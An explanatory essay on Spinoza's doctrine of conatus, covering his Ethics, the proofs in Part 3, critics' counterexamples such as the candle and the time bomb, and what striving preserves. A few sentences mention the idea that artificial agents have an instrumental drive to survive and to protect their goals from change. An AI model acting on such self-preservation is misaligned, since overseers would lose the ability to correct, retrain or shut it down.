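# Spinoza's conatus and virtue as the power of self-preservation

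## Spinoza's Ethics and the terms it uses

Conatus, Latin for "striving", is the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza's term for each thing's effort, as far as it depends on itself, to persist in its being. In his *Ethics* (1677), he argued that this striving is each thing's essence, and that human virtue is the power to act from it with understanding. A much later claim about artificial agents starts from their goals instead. It holds that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive, even if the agent doesn't care about survival for its own sake, because an agent that no longer exists can do nothing to achieve its goal.

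The two claims are easy to run together. Telling them apart takes some of Spinoza's vocabulary, in which ordinary words often have unusual senses.

### The book and its form

Spinoza (1632–1677) came from a family of Portuguese Jews who had moved to Amsterdam to escape the Inquisition. He worked for a time in his father's business. In 1656 the elders of his synagogue expelled him for heresy, and he probably took up lens grinding soon afterwards. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict De Spinoza*, he began the *Ethics* in the early 1660s, and by 1665 his friends were circulating large parts of it in draft. He then put it aside to write the *Theological-Political Treatise*, a defence of freedom of thought, which was published anonymously in 1670 and caused an uproar. He had finished the *Ethics* by 1675, but kept it in his desk because he thought his enemies were too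 strong. It was published only after his death in 1677 and was banned throughout Holland in 1678. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Baruch Spinoza* records that the only book he published under his own name was an exposition of Descartes.

Spinoza modeled the *Ethics* on Euclid's geometry. A part typically opens with definitions of key terms and axioms, which he asks the reader to grant. The propositions that follow are the claims he wants to prove. Each has a demonstration, which draws on the definitions, the axioms and earlier propositions. A corollary adds a further consequence. In a scholium, or note, he leaves the chain of proof to comment, argue with opponents or put the matter more plainly, and many of his best examples are in the scholia. Scholars cite the book by part and number, often in a shorthand such as E3p6, which means Part 3, proposition 6. R. H. M. Elwes's translation,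 which Project Gutenberg put online in 2003, uses "endeavour" for striving, "emotion" for affect, and "pleasure" and "pain" for joy and sadness.

Spinoza used the geometric form partly to give his ethics the certainty of mathematics, the most admired science of the age, as Hobbes and other philosophers also tried to do in their work. Some scholars think the form is also a kind of therapy, since working through proofs trains the reader to think past passion and superstition. Spinoza's own reason, given in the preface to Part 3, is that human beings follow the same laws as everything else in nature, so he will treat their actions and desires "as though I were concerned with lines, planes, and solids".

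The proof that there is only one substance is typical of the method. A substance exists in itself, and we can conceive it without the concept of anything else (Part 1, definition 3). A mode exists in something else, and we conceive it through that other thing (definition 5). Aristotle and Descartes would have called an orange cat a substance and its colour and hunger modes, since there is no hunger without something hungry. Spinoza held that the cat itself is a mode. The only substance is God, or Nature, and cats, rocks and people are limited ways in which it exists. *Benedict de Spinoza*, an article on his metaphysics in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the substance to space. When the cat crosses the room, one region of space after another becomes furry, orange and soft.

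Spinoza argues that God is the only substance (Part 1, proposition 14). God exists (proposition 11) and by definition has every attribute, an attribute being what the intellect perceives as the essence of a substance. No two substances can share an attribute (proposition 5). Any second substance would need an attribute that God already has, so there is no second substance.

Most philosophers today think this proof fails, usually at proposition 5. Leibniz objected that two substances could share an attribute and still differ, since one might have attributes A and B and the other A and C. Rejecting the proof does less damage to the later parts than one might expect. *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the argument for striving depends mainly on two propositions of Part 3. The argument also uses the claims from Part 1 that particular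 things are modes of God's attributes and that God's power is God's essence. A reader who rejects the proof of the one substance would need some other ground for those two claims.

### Mind, body and ideas

Human beings know the one substance under two attributes, thought and extension (being spread out in space). For Spinoza it follows that a mind and its body are a single thing conceived in two ways. When a woman decides to get up from her chair, her decision and the accompanying state of her nerves and muscles are "one and the same thing" (Part 3, proposition 2, scholium), described in terms of thought or of bodies. Neither causes the other. Earlier thoughts cause the decision, earlier movements cause the bodily state, and the two chains of causes run in the same order (Part 2, proposition 7).

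If the woman's decision is her bodily state and causes a further thought, then a bodily state has caused a thought, which Spinoza says cannot happen. Jonathan Bennett, an influential modern commentator, concluded that mind and body cannot be fully identical in the *Ethics*. Michael Della Rocca replied that the truth of a causal statement depends on how we describe the things involved. A man may believe that the morning star rises in the morning without believing that the evening star does, though both are Venus. Similarly, a state might cause a thought under its mental description but not under its physical one. Della Rocca's reading lets us take Spinoza's words literally, which is a good reason to prefer it.

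An adequate idea contains what one needs to understand its object, so whatever follows from it follows from the mind itself. An inadequate idea is partial and confused because its content comes from outside causes that the mind does not understand. Spinoza's example is a tradesman's sum (Part 2, proposition 40, scholium 2). If four yards of cloth cost twelve guilders and a customer wants seven yards, the rule is to multiply the second number by the third and divide by the first, which gives 12 × 7 ÷ 4 = 21. One tradesman follows the rule because his master taught it to him, or because it has always worked with small numbers. Another knows Euclid's proof that it holds for all proportionals. Both charge twenty-one guilders, but only the second man's answer follows from something he understands.

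Inadequate ideas can also persist after a person learns the truth. In the scholium to Part 2, proposition 35, Spinoza writes that the sun looks about two hundred feet away, and that it still looks that near to someone who has learned its true distance, because the impression comes from the way the sun acts on the body. The error lay in having the impression without knowing the true distance.

### Activity, passivity and the affects

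At the start of Part 3, Spinoza calls a cause adequate when we can clearly understand its effect through that cause alone, and partial when we cannot (definition 1). We act when we are the adequate cause of something that happens inside or outside us, and are passive when we are only a partial cause of it (definition 2).

In Spinoza's sense, a person is passive when his nature alone cannot explain what he does. A drunk man who tells a secret he would have kept when sober is passive because the wine is part of the explanation, even though he moves his own lips and feels that he is choosing his words. The tradesman who works from Euclid's proof is active in this sense, even if he sits still.

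This is why ideas matter so much to the ethics. Every idea has effects, and a mind with an adequate idea acts because it contains the whole explanation of those effects. If the idea is inadequate, part of the explanation lies outside the mind, and the mind is passive (Part 3, proposition 1). Activity and passivity are matters of degree. No human being is ever wholly active, since we are parts of nature and always undergo some changes that our own nature does not explain (Part 4, proposition 4).

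A thing's power of acting is its capacity to produce effects that its own nature explains. An affect is a change in the body that raises or lowers, helps or hinders, the body's power of acting, together with the idea of that change (Part 3, definition 3). Spinoza recognises three basic affects, desire, joy and sadness, and builds the rest from them. Desire is a person's striving together with consciousness of it. Joy is the passage to a greater perfection and sadness the passage to a lesser one, where "perfection" means reality or power and implies no moral praise. For example, love is joy accompanied by the idea of an outside cause, and hatred is sadness accompanied by such an idea.

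Spinoza defines joy as a passage to greater perfection, so having a perfection is not enough to produce joy. A woman whose broken leg has healed may feel joy when she climbs her stairs again, while a neighbour with equally strong legs, who has climbed them every day for years, feels nothing in particular. In the definitions at the end of Part 3, Spinoza remarks that someone born with a perfection would possess it without joy. Joy and desire can be active, when they arise from adequate ideas. Sadness is never active, because it is a loss of power and understanding increases power (Part 3, propositions 58 and 59).

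Knowing what is good does not restrain an affect merely because the knowledge is true, just as knowing the sun's real distance does not stop it from looking close. The knowledge restrains an affect only if it is itself a stronger affect (Part 4, propositions 7 and 14). A person can therefore see the better course and take the worse, and any claim that understanding improves people has to allow for this.

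### An ethics without purposes or free will

Many older theories of ethics begin from the purpose of human beings. Spinoza rejects that starting point in the appendix to Part 1, where he also explains why people find it natural. He says people are born ignorant of causes but aware that they want what is useful to them. They find eyes for seeing, teeth for chewing, a sun that gives light and a sea full of fish. They know they did not make these things, so they suppose that somebody made them for human use, and they attribute storms and diseases to the anger of the gods.

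Spinoza then criticizes how people defend explanations by purpose. Suppose a stone falls from a roof and kills a man. Someone might explain that the wind was blowing and the man was walking past, then that the wind blew because the sea had grown rough the day before, and that the man was there because a friend had invited him. Each answer can be questioned in turn, until the person answering gives up and appeals to the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the sanctuary of ignorance". He adds that explanations by purpose put the effect in the place of the cause. They also imply that God is imperfect, since a being that acts for the sake of something must lack it.

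Human purposes are harder to eliminate. We say that a house exists to be lived in. In the preface to Part 4, Spinoza explains this purpose as an earlier cause. Somebody imagined the comforts of a home and so came to desire one, and the desire caused the building. Scholars disagree about how far he meant to take this. On Bennett's reading, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, nobody does anything for the sake of anything. A man crosses the room to the tap because light strikes his eyes and his brain and tendons move, not in order to get a glass of water. This reading is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where Spinoza states outright that people do everything for an end. His account of superstition depends on that claim, since he holds that people read purposes into nature because they have purposes themselves. It seems simpler to say that he kept human ends and took them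 to be desires, which is how he defines an end in Part 4, definition 7.

Spinoza denies free will because desires, too, have causes. The mind wills this or that because of some cause, which has another cause, and so on without end (Part 2, proposition 48). People believe themselves free because they are conscious of their actions but ignorant of what causes them. An infant, Spinoza says, believes that it freely wants milk. He accepts the odd consequence that a man exactly midway between food and drink, aware of nothing but his hunger and thirst, would die there (scholium to Part 2, proposition 49). He still allows for freedom in degrees. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is free in doing something to the extent that it follows from that person's own essence rather than from other causes.

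An ethics on these terms has to be based on what things are and what they can do, not on a purpose that people exist to fulfil or on the idea that a wrongdoer could have chosen differently with everything else the same. Spinoza therefore defines good as whatever we certainly know to be useful to us (Part 4, definition 1). He allows that the same thing may be good for one person and bad for another, as music is good for the melancholy, bad for the mourner and neither for the deaf. He equates virtue with power (Part 4, definition 8).

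### Final and instrumental goals

The modern claim about survival needs a different pair of terms, final goals and instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to achieve something else. If a man saves for a ticket to visit his sister in Lisbon, the visit is his final goal, and the money and the ticket are instrumental ones. If his sister moves to his street, he no longer wants the ticket but still wants to see her. The same activity can be an instrumental goal for a woman who swims to stay healthy and a final goal for another who swims because she likes it.

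Some instrumental goals help with many final goals. The man has to be alive to visit his sister, and he would also have to be alive to write a novel or ruin a business rival. A convergent instrumental drive is a tendency one would expect in agents with very different final goals, because it helps with most of those goals. The modern claim is that self-protection is such a drive.

Spinoza could accept the distinction for human desires, since a person can desire one thing on account of another. The distinction is harder to apply to what he calls striving. He ascribes striving to everything (Part 3, proposition 6) and identifies it with a thing's actual essence, which is what makes an existing thing the thing it is (proposition 7). On his account even a stone strives to persist, but few people would say a stone has goals of either kind.

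## The burning candle: whether a thing can destroy itself

Spinoza argues in Part 3 that no thing can destroy itself, and he draws on this claim to argue that everything strives to persist. The argument runs through five short propositions, 4 to 8, each with a proof of a few lines. Critics often bring up the time bomb and the candle, which burns away without further help once somebody has lit it.

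### The five propositions

By proposition 4, only an external cause can destroy a thing. Spinoza considers this self-evident but still gives a reason. The definition of a thing affirms its essence and does not deny it. So if we consider only the thing itself, we will find nothing in it that could destroy it.

The reason depends on what Spinoza means by an essence. If a thing's essence is given, the thing exists, and if the essence is taken away, so is the thing (Part 2, definition 2). A thing's definition states its essence. In *On the Derivation and Meaning of Spinoza's Conatus Doctrine* (2008), Viljanen adopts a suggestion by Edwin Curley, who translated the *Ethics*, that we imagine a definition as a formula for producing the thing. Such a formula is roughly like a bread recipe, which gives the steps for making a loaf but doesn't explain how loaves go mouldy. An essence that included the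 thing's destruction would be enough both to make the thing exist and to make it not exist, so it could not be an essence.

In *Spinoza's Metaphysics of Desire* (2004), Lin answers the objection that mortality seems to be part of the human essence, since all human beings necessarily die. He replies that Spinoza did not count every necessary feature as essential, and borrows an example from the contemporary philosopher Kit Fine: the Sears Tower is necessarily not the Empire State Building, but that is no part of what the Sears Tower is. Similarly, death may be necessary for each of us, since we live among things strong enough to kill us, without being part of our essence.

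In proposition 5, Spinoza claims that things are contrary, and cannot be in the same subject, to the extent that one can destroy the other. He argues that if they were in the same subject, that subject would contain something that could destroy it, which proposition 4 rules out. Lin points out that this argument is incomplete, because one part of a thing might destroy another without harming the whole. For example, white blood cells break down worn-out blood cells, and the person benefits.

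The proof depends on a narrow sense of "subject". Viljanen, drawing on the commentator Don Garrett, takes a subject to be a thing considered with only the properties that follow from its essence. In a right-angled triangle, for example, the square on the longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two. No definition could yield both that property and angles that add up to 720 degrees, because the two properties exclude each other. On this reading, the blood cells are probably not a counterexample, since the wear on them comes partly from outside and does not follow from the person's essence.

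In proposition 6, Spinoza claims that each thing, in so far as it is in itself, strives to persist in its being. He begins the proof with two claims from Part 1. Particular things, as modes, express God's attributes in a definite and limited way (proposition 25, corollary), and God's power is his essence (proposition 34), because it follows from that essence alone that God causes himself and everything else. Particular things therefore express the power by which God exists and acts. Spinoza adds that no thing contains anything that could destroy it (proposition 4), and that each thing is opposed to whatever could destroy it (proposition 5). He concludes that each thing strives to persist, as far as it can and as far as it is in itself.

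He then identifies this striving with the thing's actual essence (proposition 7). Every thing's essence produces some effects (Part 1, proposition 36), and a thing can do only what follows from its nature as other causes have determined it (Part 1, proposition 29). Its power to do anything is therefore its essence producing effects, and by proposition 6 this power is its striving to persist. A woman's striving is thus her actual essence rather than one more feature of her, like her height or her good memory. Viljanen, in *Theory of Conatus*, suggests that the word "actual" marks the essence of a thing as it exists in time, where other things act on it. Spinoza uses "formal essence" for what is eternal and unchanging.

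The striving involves no fixed span of time (proposition 8). If a thing's striving were set to last ten years, the power by which the thing exists would also destroy it after ten years, with no outside cause, contrary to proposition 4. So the span is indefinite, and the thing continues until something else destroys it. The thing may still not last long, because by the axiom of Part 4, for every particular thing in nature there is a stronger one that can destroy it.

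### The candle, the bomb and the neutron

Matson, in *Death and destruction in Spinoza's ethics* (1977), argued that the principle behind proposition 4 is not universally true, and that mistaken physics led Spinoza to it. The usual counterexamples are a candle, which burns itself out, and a time bomb, which blows itself up. Lin adds *Homage to New York*, a machine by the sculptor Jean Tinguely that set fire to itself, by design, in the garden of the Museum of Modern Art.

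Della Rocca, in *Perseverance, Power, and Eternity*, replies that we cannot explain the candle's end without mentioning that somebody lit it, and being lit is no part of a candle's essence, since many candles go unlit for years. A bomb, too, does not go off until somebody has set it. Garrett has defended proposition 4 in a similar way, by asking what Spinoza counts as an external cause. A cause can be external even if it lies within the thing's surface. The flame burns on the candle's own wick and wax, but it is external because the candle's essence does not explain it.

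The same reply covers people who harm themselves by mistake. Suppose Peter drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. Lin suggests that Peter's action is explained partly by his striving, since wine is good for him, and partly by a false belief, whose causes lie partly outside his mind. The weaker his striving is compared with those outside causes, the less his action will tend to preserve him.

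Bennett objected that "external cause" naturally means a cause outside the thing, not a cause outside its essence. On this reading, proposition 4 claims that a thing's whole condition at a given moment is never enough to destroy it, and the candle is a serious problem for that claim. Bennett thought Spinoza had forgotten about time. A candle cannot both exist and not exist at eight o'clock, but it can exist at eight and be gone by midnight.

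The text favours the narrower claim about essences, since the proof of proposition 4 refers only to a thing's definition and essence. But the narrower claim is less useful, because it gives us no reason to expect a lit candle to last the night. Della Rocca argued in an earlier essay that Spinoza proved the claim about essences but then relied on the wider claim, about a thing's whole condition, for proposition 6.

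A defender of Spinoza can also deny that a time bomb is a single thing. Lin argues that if the bomb had a definition, anything meeting that definition would have to exist before the set time and not exist afterward. But a real definition gives only the conditions for a thing's existence. So the bomb has no real definition, and its parts never make up a genuine individual.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this reply some credit, because the *Ethics* badly needs a way to tell genuine objects from mere constructs. But few people would expect a deep metaphysical difference between a lit candle and a brick. The reply also risks making proposition 4 true by stipulation, because if nothing that destroys itself counts as a thing, no counterexample is possible. A better reply for the candle is that something external lit it, which allows candles to be things. Tinguely's sculpture is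 harder to explain this way. Somebody had to switch it on, but it was designed to wreck itself, so attributing its destruction to something outside its nature is less convincing.

Della Rocca raises a more difficult case, which he calls an essential time bomb. Its essence would determine that it lasts fifteen minutes, without anyone having to set it. Spinoza holds that there must be a cause or reason for whatever exists and for whatever does not, so one might ask why the bomb should last fifteen minutes rather than five or twenty-five. A critic could answer that explanation stops at a thing's essence. Della Rocca therefore turns to the axiom of Part 4. If there is always something stronger than any given thing, something could keep the bomb in existence past its fifteen minutes, so its essence alone cannot determine when it ends.

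This argument seems too weak. When something stronger destroys a thing, Spinoza does not infer that the thing was never striving to persist. In the same way, a thing might tend by its nature to end after fifteen minutes even though something stronger could prolong it. A free neutron may be such a thing. It decays after about fifteen minutes on average, and physicists know of no outside event that triggers the decay, but inside a stable atomic nucleus a neutron can last indefinitely. Spinoza could reply that the decay must have a hidden outside cause, or that a neutron isn't a genuine thing, but he would have to argue for either claim. Cases like this make Matson's verdict hard to dismiss.

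### Not destroying oneself and preserving oneself

Even if proposition 4 is true, much more is needed to establish proposition 6. A father who plays chess with his small daughter may not be trying to lose, but it doesn't follow that he is trying to win. Similarly, a thing that does not strive to destroy itself may be striving for something other than self-preservation, or for nothing.

Leibniz made a related point in a letter of 1699 to the Dutch philosopher Burcher de Volder. A thing can keep its state until something changes it without having a force that resists the change. Lin asks why, even if an object would last for ever in a sealed jar, it should not crumble to dust as soon as we break the seal.

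Bennett located the trouble in proposition 5. At most, it shows that a thing is unlike whatever could destroy it, whereas proposition 6 requires the thing to exert itself against whatever could destroy it. Viljanen explains the difference with a distinction from Kant. Being round and being square are logically opposed, since nothing can be both. If two men push a cart from opposite sides with equal force, their pushes are also opposed, but the cart stands still and there is no contradiction. Spinoza's proof of proposition 5 concerns contradiction, but to reach proposition 6 he needs something more like the opposition between the two pushes. Bennett thought the fault beyond repair and called the whole book "broken-backed" because so much of the ethics depends on striving.

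Lin makes it clearer how much Spinoza has to prove. Let x be a thing and F something it might do, and compare two claims:

(1) If x does F, then F helps to preserve x.

(2) x does F, as far as it can, if and only if F helps to preserve x.

If only (1) were true, nothing would act against its own preservation, but a thing might do nothing while it perished. Only (2) lets us infer that if an action would help a person, he will do it if he can. Spinoza makes this kind of inference throughout Part 3, for instance when he argues that we strive to bring about whatever we imagine will lead to joy (proposition 28). Propositions 4 and 5 do not even establish (1), since they allow actions that neither help nor harm, such as humming a tune.

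### Doing without divine power

Bennett, Curley, Daniel Garber and Della Rocca all take Spinoza to derive proposition 6 from propositions 4 and 5. They treat the proof's opening lines about God's power as background, or at least as contributing little to the argument. Bennett thinks the proof depends only on proposition 5, Della Rocca thinks it depends only on proposition 4, and Garber thinks it needs both.

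Curley defended the inference. If proposition 6 were false, he reasoned, some thing would, without outside interference, do something that does not maintain its present state. It would then be destroying itself, which proposition 4 rules out. Garrett rightly questioned the last step, since someone humming a tune neither maintains nor destroys himself by doing so.

Della Rocca closes the gap by reading "strives" in a weaker sense. On his account, a thing strives to do whatever it will do unless outside causes prevent it. Nothing in a stone's essence destroys the stone, and its ceasing to exist for no reason would be a brute fact, which Spinoza does not allow. So the stone will continue to exist unless something outside it interferes, and this is all it means for the stone to strive to persist.

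The repair requires only the beliefs that things have essences and that nothing goes out of existence without a cause, so someone can accept it while rejecting Spinoza's God and single substance. Many philosophers would hesitate over those beliefs, but they are far weaker than the assumptions in Part 1 of the *Ethics*. The drawback is that, as Viljanen complains, the repair implies nothing about resistance. A stone that breaks at the first tap of a hammer has striven, in this sense, as much as any other stone.

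### Striving as a share of God's power

More commentators have recently started from the beginning of the proof. In *Striving*, Viljanen names Lin, Gwendolyn Marshall and himself as defenders of the view that proposition 6 is mainly about a power that resists opposition, and that this power comes from God.

There is good evidence beyond the proof itself that persisting takes power. In Part 1, Spinoza argues that the essence of anything God produces involves neither existence nor duration, so God must cause the thing to continue existing as well as to begin (proposition 24, corollary). Lin cites a passage from the *Political Treatise* in which Spinoza argues that a thing needs the same power to go on existing as it needed to begin, and that this can only be the power of God. If that is right, a thing needs power to persist even when nothing interferes with it, so a stone that lies in a field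 for a thousand years is exercising power the whole time.

Lin uses a baseball breaking a window to explain how the power can belong both to God and to the stone. A medieval theologian might have compared God to the thrower and a created thing to the ball, which really does break the glass but gets its force from the thrower. For Spinoza, Lin suggests, God is more like the ball and a particular thing is like the ball's momentum. We can say that either the ball or its momentum broke the window, and the momentum is only a way in which the ball exists.

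Lin then derives each part of proposition 6 from a feature of God's power. God is active, so the things that express his power are active too. God causes himself by the same power with which he produces everything, so a particular thing's power is also directed at its own existence. Although it cannot bring itself into existence, it can help to keep itself in existence. Finally, God has no free will with which to hold anything back and does everything he can, so each thing does everything it can to persist. The result is the strong claim (2).

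It is not obvious why a stone's share of divine power should go towards preserving that stone rather than God or the stone next to it. Lin answers by analysing self-causation into two conditions: x has the power to bring about the existence of y, and x is identical with y. In a finite thing, outside causes limit the power but not the identity, since identity has no degrees. This step is ingenious, but it is also the one most open to objection, since a critic may doubt that so much follows from the form of a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if things express God's power, then everything strives for something, but Spinoza's sympathisers still face the challenge that some things might strive for an end other than their own persistence.

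Viljanen agrees that the power comes from Part 1 but thinks that Spinoza needs all four of the propositions he cites. Proposition 4 is necessary because having power does not by itself rule out a thing's using that power against itself. Proposition 5, with its notion of a subject, shows that the power is for producing the effects that follow from the thing's own essence. Seventeenth-century physicists generally pictured collisions between bodies as contests that the greater force wins, and in that setting something that gave way at the first obstacle would hardly have counted as a power. So a thing that has power will resist anything it meets that is incompatible with its essence. Viljanen concedes that Spinoza carelessly wrote as though the resistance followed from proposition 5 alone.

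Viljanen also points out that Spinoza assumes, without saying so, that if nature as a whole is powerful, each part of it is too. This may not follow, since a crowd can fill a stadium though none of its members can. Viljanen answers that whatever expresses something retains the basic character of what it expresses, so an expression of God's power must itself be powerful. This is a plausible account of what Spinoza meant by "express". But someone who doubted that stones have any power of their own would probably also doubt that they express God in that sense.

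This way of filling the gap is therefore much less convincing to a reader who rejects Part 1. If cats and candles are separate things and not modes of one substance, they are not portions of a divine power. A reader who believes in a creator could instead use Thomas Aquinas's older argument that all things desire to exist, and resist what would corrupt them, because God made them like himself and God is being itself. A reader who believes in no God can still observe that animals run from danger and that wounds heal, but these facts about living things do not show that a stone strives, or prove that anything must.

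### Descartes's law and Hobbes's endeavour

Spinoza's wording is close to the first law of nature in Descartes's *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), by which "each thing, insofar as it is in itself, always continues in the same state". Both use the phrase "insofar as it is in itself", which in Descartes means roughly "unless something else interferes". In his exposition of Descartes, Spinoza explained that a body striving for motion has no thought of going anywhere. It is placed so that it would move if nothing prevented it, as a stone in a whirling sling would fly off if released.

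In Proposition 6, things strive to persist in their "being", whereas under the law they merely continue in their "state". Spinoza still wrote "state" as late as 1670, in the *Theological-Political Treatise*.

The two principles nearly coincide for the simplest bodies. Spinoza held that these bodies differ from one another only in their motion and rest, and that one in motion keeps moving until another body stops it. Della Rocca infers that a simplest body in motion would cease to exist if it stopped, so for it, continuing to move is continuing to exist. This isn't true of a cat, which can stop moving without ceasing to exist.

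Hobbes had already applied the vocabulary of motion to human desire. In *Leviathan* (1651) he used "endeavour" for the small motions inside the body that precede visible actions such as walking and speaking. He called endeavour towards something appetite or desire, and endeavour away from it aversion. The Latin for "endeavour" is also *conatus*, a word Cicero had used of human desire long before. So when Spinoza chose the term, readers could connect it with both moving stones and human wants, which made the two seem closer. Neither Descartes's law nor Hobbes's endeavour involves any purpose in nature, which must have appealed to Spinoza.

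A principle of inertia would be easier to prove than proposition 6. It needs only the premise that nothing changes its state without an outside cause, and proposition 4 gives much the same result for existence on Della Rocca's modest understanding of striving. But inertia is far too weak to explain what moves people. A hungry woman gets up and looks for bread, whereas if she merely tended to remain in her present state, she would stay hungry. By inertia alone, a man brooding over an insult would continue until something distracted him, but Spinoza argues that his mind strives to recall other things that will drive out the painful thought (Part 3, proposition 13). He derives this claim about changing one's state from the doctrine of striving.

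The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this as one of Spinoza's main problems. Proposition 6 is most plausible for stones if it is a principle of inertia, but most plausible for people if it means that they actively pursue their own advantage. It is also unclear what striving would be in a mind, since we understand a body's tendency to move, but only bodies move. Spinoza calls striving "will" when it relates to the mind alone and "appetite" when it relates to mind and body together (Part 3, proposition 9, scholium), but these names do not explain what a mind's striving is.

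Viljanen's solution treats the change from "state" to "being" as significant. If a thing's being includes whatever follows from its essence, then a person whom outside causes have left in a poor condition, such as the hungry woman, may have to change her state to persist in her being.

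## The poet who lost his memory: what is preserved

If each thing strives to persist in its being, we need to know what its being is. Spinoza comes closest to an answer in a scholium about death (Part 4, proposition 39). He had heard of a Spanish poet who fell ill and recovered, but remembered so little of his past life that he would not believe he had written his own plays and tragedies. If the man had forgotten his native language too, Spinoza adds, one might have taken him for a grown-up child.

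Spinoza sees no reason to accept that a body dies only when it becomes a corpse, and he thinks experience suggests otherwise. A living body might change into one with a completely different nature. The earlier body would then have died, even though its blood still circulated and the other signs by which people usually judge a body to be alive continued. Spinoza does not claim that this happened to the poet, and writes only that he would hardly call such a man the same.

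Spinoza offers the example of infants to readers who find the story incredible. A grown man thinks an infant's nature is so different from his own that he would never believe he had been one if he could not infer it from other people. Spinoza then drops the subject to avoid giving superstitious people material for new questions.

### The ratio of motion and rest

The scholium relies on the physics in a digression after proposition 13 of Part 2. Several bodies make up one individual when other bodies press them together, or when they pass their motions to one another in a fixed ratio. This ratio is the individual's form, and the individual lasts as long as the ratio does.

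A body can change in many ways while the ratio of motion and rest among its parts stays the same. New parts of the same kind can replace old ones, the parts can grow or shrink in proportion, some can move in a new direction, and the whole can move or stand still. A boy who eats his dinner, grows two inches in a year, waves his arms and walks to school has gone through all these changes and is still the same individual. But if the ratio changes, the body takes on another form, which for Spinoza means that the original body no longer exists. He therefore holds in proposition 39 that whatever preserves the ratio among the parts of the human body is good, and whatever alters it is bad.

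Spinoza thinks memory depends on the body. Outside things leave traces in the body's soft parts, and we move from one idea to another according to the order in which things have affected the body (Part 2, proposition 18, scholium). A soldier who sees hoofprints in the sand thinks of a horseman and then of war, while a farmer thinks of a plough and a field. If the poet could read his own tragedy and recall nothing about writing it, the traces must have disappeared or lost their connections, so his body was no longer quite the same as when he wrote it.

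That still does not show that the ratio had changed. Spinoza never specifies what the ratio is in a human being or how to measure it, and he remarks that a full account of bodies is not his purpose. The poet still breathed, walked and spoke Spanish. One could reasonably conclude that his ratio survived and that he was the same man with a serious injury. Spinoza's physics is too sketchy to settle the matter.

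### State, identity and power

Suppose the poet strove to persist throughout his illness. He might have been striving to keep his present state, to remain the same individual, or to keep his power of acting. Spinoza's wording changed over the years, and the changes affect which of these interpretations we should choose.

In the *Short Treatise*, which Viljanen dates to 1661 or 1662 in *Striving*, Spinoza says that each thing strives to "preserve itself in its state, and bring itself to a better one". Viljanen points out that Spinoza also denied there that things have any power to preserve themselves or produce anything, and attributed all power to God. In the *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), Spinoza says that a thing strives to persist in its state by its own power and for its own sake alone, but he no longer mentions a better state. In the *Ethics*, he replaces "state" with "being".

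If a feverish poet strove only to persist in his state, he would have stayed feverish, just as the hungry woman would have stayed hungry, unless "state" means something more lasting than a present condition. The *Short Treatise* adds a striving toward a better state, so the poet can strive to recover, but Spinoza doesn't explain how one tendency could both keep a thing as it is and improve it. Saying that the poet strives to persist in his "being" avoids this difficulty if "being" refers to the nature he has in both sickness and health.

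This nature limits what he can strive for. In the preface to Part 4, Spinoza remarks that a horse would be destroyed just as completely by changing into a man as by changing into an insect. When he describes someone as passing to a greater perfection, he means that the person's power of acting increases while the person's essence stays the same. So if a doctor had offered the poet a far better mind that had nothing to do with his old one, his striving would have given him no reason to accept. (Writers on artificial agents make a similar point about goals, which they expect an agent to protect from change.)

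But remaining the same individual cannot be all that matters. Spinoza's proof of proposition 39 depends on proposition 38, where he argues that anything is useful to us if it makes the body able to be affected in more ways, or to affect other bodies in more ways. Preserving the ratio is good because it preserves these abilities. A woman in a permanent coma might keep her ratio for decades, but this proof gives very little reason to call her condition good. The length of her life does not make her condition better either, because Spinoza holds that nothing is more perfect for having existed longer.

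A body can gain power while the ratio stays the same. Spinoza's example is mirth, a joy that affects all parts of the body equally, so the body's power grows while its parts keep their proportion. Mirth is always good and cannot be excessive (Part 4, proposition 42). A pleasure that affects one part more than the rest can be excessive, because it may dominate the body and leave it unfit for much else, as happens to a heavy drinker. Spinoza admits that mirth is easier to conceive than to observe. The best answer to the question about the poet is therefore that he strove to preserve a particular nature along with its power to produce effects.

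Growing up is a harder case. An infant's body can do very little and depends mostly on outside causes, and Spinoza thinks its mind is scarcely conscious of itself, God or things. He writes that in this life we strive above all to change the infant's body into another that is capable of a great many things and joined to a mind highly conscious of all three (Part 5, proposition 39, scholium). Elsewhere in Part 5 he says that nobody pities infants for being unable to walk or reason, because we regard infancy as natural, but that if most people were born fully grown, we would pity the few born as infants.

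If the adult had a different nature from the infant, growing up would kill the infant, and by the doctrine of striving infants ought to resist it. However, Spinoza adds that the infant should change only as far as its nature allows. It seems best to suppose, then, that the ratio holds while the child grows, so that one individual gains power. But then the comparison with infants weakens his case, because if a baby can become a playwright without dying, it is harder to believe that a playwright dies when he loses his memories but keeps his language.

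Spinoza also hopes that, as the child develops, imagination and memory will become insignificant compared with the intellect. He argues that the more a mind understands, the less death harms it, because the part that understands is eternal, while imagination and memory perish with the body. So even if the poet's memory loss was a kind of death, he lost what would matter least to a wise person.

An essay on the website Critical Legal Thinking takes the sentence about the infant's body as evidence of a second, neglected striving to persist in becoming, in addition to the striving to persist in being. The essay is right that Spinoza uses the same Latin verb in that sentence and in Part 3. But he gives no separate proof of a second striving, and a second striving is unnecessary if the one in Part 3 is already directed at greater power.

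### From persistence to greater power

Spinoza moves from self-preservation to greater power in Part 3, proposition 12, where he claims that the mind strives, as far as it can, to imagine things that increase the body's power of acting. He argues that while we imagine an outside thing as present, our body is affected in a way that involves that thing's nature. If the thing strengthens the body, imagining it does too, and the mind's power of thinking rises with the body's power (proposition 11). So someone recovering from an illness who pictures himself walking by the sea is already slightly stronger. Since the mind strives to persist, Spinoza concludes, it strives to imagine such things. Proposition 13, which covers the man brooding over an insult, is the counterpart for things that weaken the body.

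The conclusion appears to go beyond the premises. A man can persist for years with exactly the strength he has now, so striving to persist does not obviously involve striving for more strength.

Della Rocca has offered two explanations. In 2008 he argued that people, and other beings of similar complexity, can foresee losses of power. Because they find the prospect painful and the possible losses are many, they try to gather as much power as they can in advance. On this account, they seek greater power as a means to survival. Stones and tables foresee nothing, so they strive only to persist.

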